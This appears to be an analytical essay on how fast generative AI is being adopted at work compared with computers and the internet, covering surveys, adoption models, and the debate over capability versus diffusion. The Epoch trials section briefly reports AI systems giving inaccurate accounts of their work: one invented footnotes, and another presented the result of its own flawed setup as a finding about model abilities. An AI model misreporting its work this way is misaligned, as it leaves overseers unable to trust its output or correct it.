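GPT-2 is a doubtful choice for the first usable product. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, and hardly anyone could have used it for work. Accountants, by contrast, bought the Apple II to run a spreadsheet program. Businesses could build products on GPT-3 from 2020. Counting from then, generative AI would be about six years old in the spring of 2026.

Esposito and Zhang also date two other events for each technology. One is the breakthrough, which for AI is AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in a 2012 contest began the current wave of research. The other is the product that became a mass standard, which for AI is ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues count from the mass-market product. These dates give three comparisons with the computer:

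| Clock starts at | Computers: years to 46% of workers (1993) | Generative AI: years to 45% of workers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (microprocessor, 1971; AlexNet, 2012) | 22 | 13.5 |
| First usable product (Apple II, 1977; GPT-2, 2019) | 16 | 7 |
| Mass standard (IBM PC, 1981; ChatGPT, 2022) | 12 | 3.5 |

Generative AI is ahead of the computer by eight and a half to nine years in every row. This lead is stable because the two technologies passed through the three stages at similar intervals. The ratio varies more with the starting point. AI spread more than three times as fast as the computer if the count starts at ChatGPT, but only 1.6 times as fast if it starts at AlexNet. The lead disappears only if the counts for the two technologies start at different kinds of event, such as AlexNet for AI and the IBM PC for computers.

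The comparison with the internet is less reliable, because 1995 could count as either the first usable product or the start of the mass market. If 1995 corresponds to the release of GPT-2, the internet was slightly ahead after about six and a half years, when 42% of workers used it, compared with 37% for AI, though AI has since caught up. If 1995 corresponds to the release of ChatGPT, AI is far ahead, because only about 20% of workers used the internet three and a half years after its commercial opening. The comparison with ChatGPT seems fairer, because companies had already been selling internet access for about five years by 1995.

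AI's lead is larger when use outside work also counts. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that 61.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. PCs took about 20 years after the IBM PC's release to reach a similar share. Cost explains much of the difference, since ChatGPT was free and the cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981 without a screen or disk drive.

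### What firms report

The best source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million employers outside farming. The bureau splits them into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks, so each firm receives the survey every twelve weeks for a year. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% responded during the winter of 2025–26, though that was still some 117,000 businesses.

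Until autumn 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". An insurer that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no. The share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% two years later. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share was 17.3%. Joining the two series would make AI use by firms appear to nearly double in two months.

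With the new wording, reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services, such as law and consulting, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Many manufacturers were probably using AI in the office rather than on the production line.

Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT. Two-thirds used it only to help people with existing tasks, and 2% reported that it had reduced employment.

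Firms' use has risen steadily since then. The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the bureau's results for each survey. Nationally, 20.6% of firms used AI in mid-May 2026 and 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October. At the average pace since November 2025, half of firms would use AI around the end of 2029, and somewhat sooner at the pace since May. These forecasts are crude because they assume a constant pace, and some small firms may never have much use for AI.

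Firms have also been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. In the winter survey, they expected the share to reach 22% within six months, and by July it was between 21% and 22%. Goldschlag found that under the old wording, firms also anticipated an acceleration in early 2025. Firms' stated plans are probably a better guide to adoption over the next six months than any historical precedent.

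Short-term changes can still be misleading. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use falling among companies with at least 250 employees. Willison updated the chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) and found that AI use among these companies, as measured by the broader question, had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

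The survey wording changed again that month, after a presidential order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The new term has made little visible difference so far. The result was 24.2% in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the second.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the payments company Ramp, which found that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Ramp's figure is based on companies' spending, so it does not depend on anyone's memory or definition of AI. But it covers only Ramp's own customers, who are probably keener on new software than the average restaurant or building firm, and it leaves out the use of free tools.

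### Hours assisted and hours saved

To measure depth of use, Bick and colleagues also ask how often and for how long people use AI, and how much longer their work would have taken without it.

The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week. Workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours, up from 4.1% in late 2024, and the time they reported saving rose from 1.6% of work hours to 2.2%. The latest reported saving is equivalent to 53 minutes per 40-hour week when averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, or about 21 minutes for each hour spent using AI.

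Nearly all of the growth in assisted hours came from new users. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that the average time a user spent with AI at work had stayed flat since November 2024. This is surprising because the models improved so much in that time. New users may start with light use, which would lower the average and offset an increase among experienced users. Better models may also finish the same work in less time.

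These estimates could be too high or too low. People can easily exaggerate how much time a tool saves them, especially if they don't count the time spent correcting its mistakes. The questions also suit chatbots better than agents. If a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works alone for three hours, it isn't obvious how many hours the programmer should report. As agents take on more work, hours of human use will become a poorer measure of how much work AI does.

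No equivalent figure exists for how intensively people used computers in 1984 or the internet in 2001, so nobody can tell whether intensity of use is growing unusually fast for AI. A secretary who typed letters on a word processor all day in 1984 may well have used a computer more intensively than the typical AI user now uses AI.

### Why workers and firms give different answers

Surveys from late 2025 and early 2026 give very different impressions of how far AI had spread in American workplaces.

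| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI in any function | 32% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers at firms where staff use AI for tasks | 41% |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

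The most important reason that the share of firms using AI is lower than the share of workers using it is firm size. According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but those firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. In a hypothetical economy, 99 firms have ten workers each and one firm has 1,000. If only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms use it, but that firm employs about half of all workers. If 60% of its staff use AI themselves, about 30% of all workers use it.

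Weighting by employment removes only part of the disagreement. The share of workers whose firm uses AI should be higher than the share who use it themselves, because some people at those firms don't use it. The census figures show the reverse, with 32% of workers at firms that use AI and 41% using it themselves. Even the share of workers at firms where anyone uses AI for a task is no higher than the share who say they use it themselves.

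One explanation is that employees use AI without telling their employer. Bonney and colleagues found some firms that had not adopted AI but whose workers used it for tasks, and others that had adopted it but whose workers did not. Allen doubts that secret use is still a major cause, because so many executives report that their firms use AI. Respondents to the census survey may instead ignore minor uses, because the bureau had spent two years asking them about AI in production. About a tenth of respondents answer that they do not know. The online worker survey may also attract people who are comfortable with technology, although its results for ChatGPT match those of a survey that included people without internet access.

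Executives give the highest figures for AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. But nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

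The worker survey is best for predicting how many people will be familiar with AI, but the number of business functions that use AI is more useful for predicting when firms will reorganise around it. By that measure, most firms had barely started.

### The United States and Europe

Leading chatbots become available in the United States and most of Europe within weeks of each other, but Americans use them more. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 43% of American workers surveyed in January and February 2026 used AI for their jobs, compared with 36% in Britain, 26% in Italy and an average of 32% across six European countries.

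The gap in intensity of use was wider. Americans spent 5.2% of their work hours using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The kind of gap in intensity that Comin and Mestieri found between rich and poor countries may therefore also arise between rich ones.

In Europe, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used at least one AI technology in 2025, compared with fewer than 10% in Greece, Poland and Romania. These figures are not comparable with the American ones, because the European survey asks about eight specific technologies. The leading countries have tended to pull further ahead since 2023. A forecast based on American workers will therefore be too early for most other countries, probably by several years in some.

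### Programmers and receptionists

Generative AI use varies more between occupations than between countries. In surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick and colleagues found that 81% of computer programmers, 80% of chief executives and 79% of software developers used generative AI for their jobs. The share was 11% for fast-food workers, 10% for practical nurses and 8% for receptionists.

Some occupations adopted generative AI very quickly. Among managers, use rose from 49.6% to 71.9% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. That increase was larger than the rise in computer use among all workers between 1984 and 1993. Averages for the whole workforce can therefore hide occupations in which AI has gone from optional to normal within a year or two.

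AI's capabilities explain only part of this variation. Several scores predict which occupations AI could affect most, and they account for between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use. Office and administrative staff use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of rules about private data. People with more control over their own work tend to use it more than predicted.

Use is also limited within occupations. Bick and colleagues asked workers which of their main tasks they regularly used AI for, and no task had a rate above 70%. Even among people who design websites or web applications, only 55% used AI for that task. People who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, so use could spread to more tasks as workers gain experience.

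The lag can be short in a favourable occupation such as software development. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. In a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in May 2023, 44% of respondents used AI tools for their development work, and a year later 62% did. If 44% counts as common, coding assistants became common one year after general sale and two years after the preview. If "common" means almost 80%, as in the surveys by Bick and colleagues, they took three to four years from general sale.

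Neither survey is ideal. Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part, while Bick and colleagues count any use of generative AI at work, including a developer who uses a chatbot only to write emails. But the errors would have to be very large for the true delay to be a decade rather than a few years. Coding assistants, like chess and Go programs, are easy for users to install and check.

### Is generative AI the fastest ever?

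The strongest evidence that generative AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies is the share of people who use it at all. Three and a half years after the first mass-market product, a larger share of working-age Americans use generative AI than used PCs or the internet at the same point. Smartphones also spread more slowly, with 35% of American adults owning one in May 2011, almost four years after the first iPhone.

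It is still too strong to call generative AI the fastest-adopted technology ever, because these comparisons cover only a few large technologies in one country. Some free online services also spread very quickly. Goldschlag notes, for example, that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% between 2005 and 2010. Generative AI probably spread faster than that, but a much narrower product, such as a popular game, could have spread even faster.

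At work, generative AI has clearly spread faster than the computer did. It has also spread faster than the internet if we count from the release of ChatGPT, but only about as fast if we count from GPT-2. There is no good record of how quickly firms adopted computers, because no one surveyed them about it every two weeks in the early 1980s. Esposito and Zhang compare the 24% of firms that use AI with the 25% of workers who used computers in 1984, but a firm counts as a user even if only one of its employees uses AI.

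Electricity is no better as a benchmark for firms. Esposito and Zhang count from the Niagara power line of 1896 and find that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. The delay is 21 years if we count from about 1883, when motors first drove factory machinery. Either way, the one-tenth share measures how much of the work electricity did. The nearest equivalent for AI is the 6.3% of work hours in which people use it. But consulting a chatbot during an hour of work is much weaker evidence of dependence than running a machine that stops when its motor does.

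## How rapid gains in capability change the delay

The models that American workers used in 2026 were far better than the ChatGPT of 2022. This rapid improvement gives firms more reason to adopt AI, but it can also lead them to wait for the next version.

### When adoption pays

A firm that wants AI to take over part of its work first has to connect the model to its software, train staff and change procedures. In a simple threshold model, the firm adopts when the benefit repays this integration cost within its planning period:

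bT > C

- *b* is the yearly benefit, after paying for the AI itself.
- *T* is the number of years the firm looks ahead.
- *C* is the integration cost, which the firm pays once.

In a hypothetical group of firms, each would gain $8,000 a year from adoption and counts five years of gains when deciding whether to adopt. Their integration costs are spread evenly from nothing to $100,000. Each firm would gain $40,000 over the five years, so adoption pays off for the 40% whose costs are below that.

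| Change | Benefit over five years | Range of integration costs | Firms that adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $0–100,000 | 40% |
| Better models double the benefit | $80,000 | $0–100,000 | 80% |
| AI halves the cost of integration | $40,000 | $0–50,000 | 80% |
| Both | $80,000 | $0–50,000 | 100% |

Adoption can be sudden in this model. If most firms have similar integration costs, one modest improvement can carry many of them over the threshold in the same year, even though several earlier improvements of the same size had no effect.

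A better model doesn't bring more benefit for every task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judges that Anthropic's strongest public model is not appreciably better than the company's Opus 5.5 for most purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that many tasks already cannot justify the stronger model's price. For these tasks, a lower price matters more than a better model, and *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. But lower token prices help little if most of the expense is integration.

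### AI that does the integration

Much of the integration cost is software work, which AI increasingly does itself. Old programs often have no convenient way for other software to connect to them, but a model can operate them through the screen, as an employee would. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Few firms would let Astra handle customer records unsupervised at that failure rate, but it could already help set up and test a new system.

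AI can also rewrite the old program. The best-documented case is Bun, a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, whose creator describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it suffered from memory leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, prevents many such errors automatically.

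Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, many copies of Claude translated all 1,448. The first full attempt went wrong within minutes because the copies were undoing one another's work, so Sumner restricted which commands they could use. At least two other copies checked each copy's code for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. About 64 copies ran at once at the peak. The copies then fixed errors until the whole test suite passed.

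The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. Without AI, the team would never have done it and would realistically have kept repairing the old version. In the threshold model, AI reduced *C* enough to make the project worthwhile.

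Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to the model, so the estimate of what engineers would have needed comes from an interested party. The finished program is easier to judge. The rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and fixed 128 bugs in the old version. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026.

Few firms could copy this rewrite today. Bun's test suite made more than a million checks and did not depend on the program's language, so it could show whether the new version behaved like the old one. A bank may have far fewer tests for a thirty-year-old payment system, and nobody left who remembers why it rounds interest in a certain way. Checking also took longer than writing. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, but eight weeks later it was available only as a preview. The rewrite deliberately left the tool's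 behaviour unchanged, so users had nothing to learn, and it is little evidence of how hard it is to retrain staff or change who approves what.

### Waiting for the next version

A buyer who expects a much better product next year may sensibly refuse a good one today. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made this argument in a 1976 essay, later reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). He thought economists had neglected how such expectations affect the speed at which firms adopt inventions. A firm that looks backward or irrational to an observer who assumes the technology will stay the same may simply expect it to improve. In *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, Weiss (1994) tested a model of firms that expect improvements and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

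The value of waiting depends on what an upgrade costs. For example, a firm might have an integration cost of 10 and a horizon of five years. Today's model would bring in 8 a year, and next year's would bring in 16. Replacing today's model with next year's would cost *s*, which covers retesting, rewriting instructions and retraining staff.

| Choice | Total benefit | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
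| Adopt now and never upgrade | 5 × 8 = 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Wait a year, then adopt | 4 × 16 = 64 | 10 | 54 |
| Adopt now and upgrade next year | 8 + 64 = 72 | 10 + *s* | 62 − *s* |

If the firm could never upgrade, it should wait. If it can upgrade, adopting now is better whenever *s* is less than 8, the benefit it would lose by not adopting in the first year.

The size of next year's improvement does not affect that condition. If next year's model brought in 100 a year instead of 16, waiting would net 390 and adopting now would net 398 − *s*, so adopting now would still be better whenever *s* is below 8. Rapid progress is therefore a reason to wait only when upgrading is expensive. It is a very strong reason for a firm that can choose only once. If the yearly benefit doubled every year, such a firm would do best to wait until the fourth or fifth year.

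Factory owners who installed a new power system in 1900 were close to that position, but most AI users are not, because they can switch models easily. Switching is harder for a hospital that must validate each new version, or for a firm that has built elaborate checks around one model's weaknesses. AI is probably making these switches easier too. Sumner says that until very recently a project like Bun could choose its programming language only once.

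AI that does integration work can nevertheless encourage waiting, because next year's model may also be cheaper to install. Suppose the integration cost falls from 10 to 4 for firms that wait. Waiting then nets 60, and adopting now is better only if *s* is less than 2. In general, the firm should adopt now if

s + (C₀ − C₁) < b₀,

where *C₀* and *C₁* are this year's and next year's integration costs and *b₀* is the benefit of using today's model for a year. A company that is considering a large custom project to connect AI to its old software might reasonably delay it if it expects the next model to make most of that work unnecessary. It has no such reason to delay buying chatbot subscriptions, which it can cancel.

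### When a riskier technology improves faster

Waiting can also be worthwhile for society, because the risks may become clearer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new, faster-growing one that might be dangerous. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable system can do more harm. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

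A planner who weighs all the costs starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm. In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman use for their numerical example, a sector should adopt when its damage, as a multiple of its output with the new technology, is less than

L = 1 + (ρ − g_N) × [(1 − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g_O)].

- *g_N* and *g_O* are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.
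- *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future.
- *r* is the quality of the old technology as a fraction of the new one's.
- *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous.
- *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike.
- *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back.

Faster growth of the new technology has two opposing effects on *L*. It makes *r* fall sooner, which raises *L* and favours adoption. But it also shrinks *ρ* − *g_N*, which lowers *L*, because the discounted total of irreversible damage becomes very large when the damage grows almost as fast as society discounts it.

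Their example assumes a 4% discount rate, 2% growth for the old technology and a 20% initial chance that the new one is dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the adopting sectors could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these values, and as long as no disaster occurs, the formula gives the following paths.

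| Optimal adoption | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 3% of sectors | 5% of sectors |
| After 40 years | 78% of sectors | 30% of sectors |
| Complete | After about 43 years | After about 59 years |

For roughly the first two decades the faster technology should spread slightly faster. After that it should spread much more slowly.

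The dates deserve little weight. Growth in the faster case is just below the 4% discount rate, and in the model optimal adoption falls to zero as growth approaches that rate. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mostly through use, they would learn much less with every sector held back, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest trying the technology in a few sectors first.

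Firms in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt faster than is optimal, and the optimal path is therefore not a forecast. To correct this, Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxing use of the new technology, or letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while banning it elsewhere until a set date. A forecaster who uses their result must therefore also predict what regulators will do. If regulators respond to more capable models with stricter rules for hospitals or power grids, rapid progress could lengthen the delay there and shorten it for office work.

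### Missing capability or slow diffusion

The threshold model treats AI's benefits and the obstacles to using it as separate quantities, but people disagree about which of them explains the delay so far. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, calls slow diffusion an excuse. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that firms outside software development get little value from AI because the models still cannot do most jobs. A June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) also rejected the idea that large companies were holding back because their managers were too stodgy.

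Patel thinks companies would adopt true AI workers faster than they bring in new employees. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and pick up what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, whereas an employer could start another copy of a model it had already tested. Companies hire people constantly despite these difficulties, so he expects them to be even more willing to take on AI workers.

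Patel thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. A biologist told Patel about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's work includes many small tasks like this. Building a training programme for each task would cost more than it saved, while a human assistant could learn from a few corrections. Patel also points out that AI companies pay others to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or Excel. They would have less need to do so if they expected their models to pick up such skills at work. Patel expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

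Patel's argument from revenue is weaker, because revenue depends on price as well as usefulness. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel argues that firms would spend trillions on a real substitute, far more than AI companies now earn. But if several developers sold equally good AI workers, competition would push the price towards the cost of running them, which could be a few dollars an hour. AI could then do a large share of office work while its developers earned only a small fraction of the wages it replaced.

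Narayanan and Kapoor answer that law, liability and coordination between people lie outside the model, so a better model does not remove them. The comparison with hiring partly supports them. A new accountant can hold a licence, sign the accounts and answer for them in court, which an AI system currently can't do. People face such barriers too. A surgeon who moves abroad may need years to requalify despite already having the necessary skill, while a programmer may start work within weeks. A new employee also usually fills a role the firm has already designed for a person, whereas much faster AI workers would soon be waiting for managers' approval.

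One way to separate the two explanations is to look for workplaces where the outside barriers are low. Epoch AI is a good example, because its staff study AI, use it heavily and mostly need no regulator's permission to change how they work. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, gave AI systems three tasks from the job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how they failed all three:

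- *Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.* The site worked, but many of its results were wrong. Ho gave AI an even chance of succeeding by late 2027.
- *Writing an article from supplied data.* After two rounds of comments, the draft still had so many errors that Ho would have preferred to start again. The even-chance date was late 2028 or early 2029.
- *Publishing a finished article online.* The system copied the main text but invented the footnotes. The even-chance date was mid-2028.

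Epoch ran a larger trial that October, with six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that an employee's work would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none of the six met the standard for employees.

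Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the October trial. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So adoption followed quickly once the model was good enough, as Patel would predict. An improvement from meeting 60% of the criteria to meeting 65% changes little for an employer who must still check and repair everything, but an improvement from 95% to 100% lets the employer hand over the task. Steady progress on tests can therefore produce long periods with little change in how people work, followed by abrupt changes in particular tasks.

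Freelance work also has few outside barriers to using AI, because a client who commissions a logo or an animation needs only an acceptable file. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the share of such projects on which human judges rated the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best system managed 2.5% when the benchmark appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Despite this sixfold improvement, the model still fell short on more than four-fifths of the projects, so the main obstacle here, too, is the model's capability.

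More capable models do not remove every cause of delay. AI screening for diabetic eye disease stayed rare for years after its approval, and a more capable model would not have provided the billing codes or changed how clinics refer patients. Capability also does not easily explain the differences between firms that use the same models.

On this evidence, Patel is mostly right about why AI had not replaced many office workers by late 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right about what will hold it back in medicine and law once it is good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation should account for more of the delay as models improve, because fewer tasks will need a better model. Epoch's experience with charts does not show that whole occupations will change as fast as single tasks. Ho expects the bottleneck to move to other parts of the job. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch's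 podcast than the staff do, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

The many small jumps may never show up as one large jump. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* notes that American economic growth has stayed close to 2% a year for most of the country's history, even as technology transformed daily life. That would make sense if different tasks crossed their thresholds in different years.

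### Whether fast deployment creates resistance

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that rapid progress slows itself down. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht describes three sources of friction that grow with the speed of deployment:

- *Strain on developers.* A company that gains customers very quickly has to hire support staff, lawyers and managers, and may lose the culture that made it inventive. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three effects.
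- *Competition for chips.* The supply of computing power depends on investments made years earlier. If a new model is very useful, customers need more of that power to run it, and developers have less for training its successor.
- *Public backlash.* People may accept gradual change but resist losing their trades within a few years, and politicians will compete to represent them.

The first two pressures slow the development of new models, while backlash can slow both development and use. Leicht doubts that a race with China would make the American government ignore these pressures. If AI were useful enough to justify a state-led race, the government would also want to run it throughout the armed forces, which would require the same chips as developing new models. A president elected on promises about jobs would have strong reasons to restrict AI that was destroying jobs.

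So far the shortage of chips seems to have limited use more than development. Anthropic restricted how much its subscribers could use Fable 5 in July 2026, but had replaced it with two better versions by mid-November. Mowshowitz says the second is also considerably cheaper than the first. Anthropic faced a weaker trade-off between serving customers and improving its models than Leicht's argument implies, though its next models might have come sooner with more chips.

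Backlash is harder to assess, because AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale Leicht has in mind. Leicht compares the sudden automation of weaving, which led to violent uprisings, with the slower mechanisation of farming, which gave people time to adjust. But the uprisings did not stop the spread of power looms in Britain, which rose from about 2,400 in 1813, soon after the worst riots, to about 100,000 twenty years later. Unlike the weavers, today's office workers can vote, and they include many of the lawyers and officials who would write and apply any restrictions. Backlash is therefore more likely to lengthen the delay for AI than it was for looms, especially in licensed professions, which already have organisations to defend them.

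### The lag of AI and the lag of one capability level

Each level of AI capability has its own lag, which starts when a model first reaches that level and ends when a large share of people regularly use a model at least as good. Much of the dispute over how fast AI spreads comes from treating it as one technology with one lag. OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying subscribers in March 2023, and in May 2024 it gave free users limited access to GPT-4o, which was at least as capable. That level of capability took 14 months to reach free users, and regular use by a large share of people took longer. Counting from the first neural networks instead would make either lag more than sixty years.

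Anyone can download a model of a given capability fairly soon after closed models first reach it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Staff at the company that builds a model can start using it before its release.

When capability grows quickly, even a short lag can leave most users far behind the best models. One common measure of capability is the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to Epoch AI, the longest length achieved has doubled roughly twice a year. At that rate, if typical users are two years behind, the best models can handle tasks about 16 times as long as the models those users rely on can. If progress were half as fast, the same lag would make the difference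 only about fourfold.

The capability gap between the best AI models and those in common use can grow even while adoption speeds up. If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every year, and models take two years to come into common use, the best models can handle tasks four times as long as commonly used models can. If the length doubles every six months and the lag is 18 months, they can handle tasks eight times as long. A widening gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that firms are adopting AI more slowly.

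Later levels of capability often spread faster than the first, because firms have already done some of the work. An insurer that has approved a supplier, connected a chatbot to its records and trained its staff can move to a better chatbot within days. Fink and colleagues found the same pattern in mobile networks. The advantage disappears when a new level makes a different kind of use possible. The insurer may have to start again with security and liability before it lets an agent settle claims, even though the agent runs on the same supplier's model. Other firms will go straight to agents without having used a chatbot much.

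*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, deployment and the transformation of society, but surveys about when AI will arrive can obscure these distinctions. The paper cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, and it treats the later date as including deployment. The 69-year gap is not evidence of how long deployment takes, because respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, when answering both questions. The gap probably comes from asking about tasks in one question and whole occupations in the other.

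To forecast when AI will do half of all office work, estimate when it will be able to do that work and add the lag for that level of capability. If AI becomes able to do the work in 2031 and firms take six years to use it widely, the forecast is 2037. That is 15 years after ChatGPT's release, but for the first nine the models would not have been good enough. A forecaster who mistook those nine years for slow diffusion and added a similar delay after 2031 would count the missing capability twice. Attributing the entire delay before 2031 to missing capability, and so expecting no lag afterwards, would leave out the six years firms need to change.

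## Effects of AI that do not wait for wide use

A forecast based on the deployment lag assumes that a technology's effects arrive with wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor make this assumption when they argue that risks materialise at deployment. It is almost true by definition for national productivity, which is an average over every firm. But some effects can occur when a technology has only a few users, and a few can occur when only its developer uses it.

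### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. It dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later and another on Nagasaki three days after that. Estimates of deaths from the two bombings by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, though historians dispute how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan.

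By the standard applied to telephones and electric cars, nuclear weapons have never been widely deployed. Nine of nearly 200 countries have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. So their deployment lag is 81 years so far, but that figure is no guide to when they began to matter. Nuclear power, which uses much of the same physics, took decades to spread, like the other electricity technologies that Gross and colleagues reviewed. Two uses of the same scientific advance can therefore begin to matter decades apart.

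The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weaker when it comes to who can get the technology. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and only governments could repeat it. Frontier models are also expensive to create, but copying one costs almost nothing, and developers sell access to the public.

### Research inside a laboratory

A theorem needs to be proved only once, and then every mathematician can build on it, including those who have never used AI. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof eight days later with a software-checked version, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November it released a proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps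 and no fewer, which Andreas Maier discusses in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

Practical benefits from such results will still take time. Somebody has to turn a method into software, and a method that is faster on enormous matrices may be slower on the sizes that engineers use.

Other laboratory results have had consequences within weeks or months. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, and three days before the announcement the National Security Agency advised an immediate move to newer standards, which do not share the weaknesses. The models had therefore changed official advice to the whole country before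 any customer could use them. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods.

These findings came only four months after Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which reported two results from its model Claude Mythos Preview. One result significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, but neither affected any system in use.

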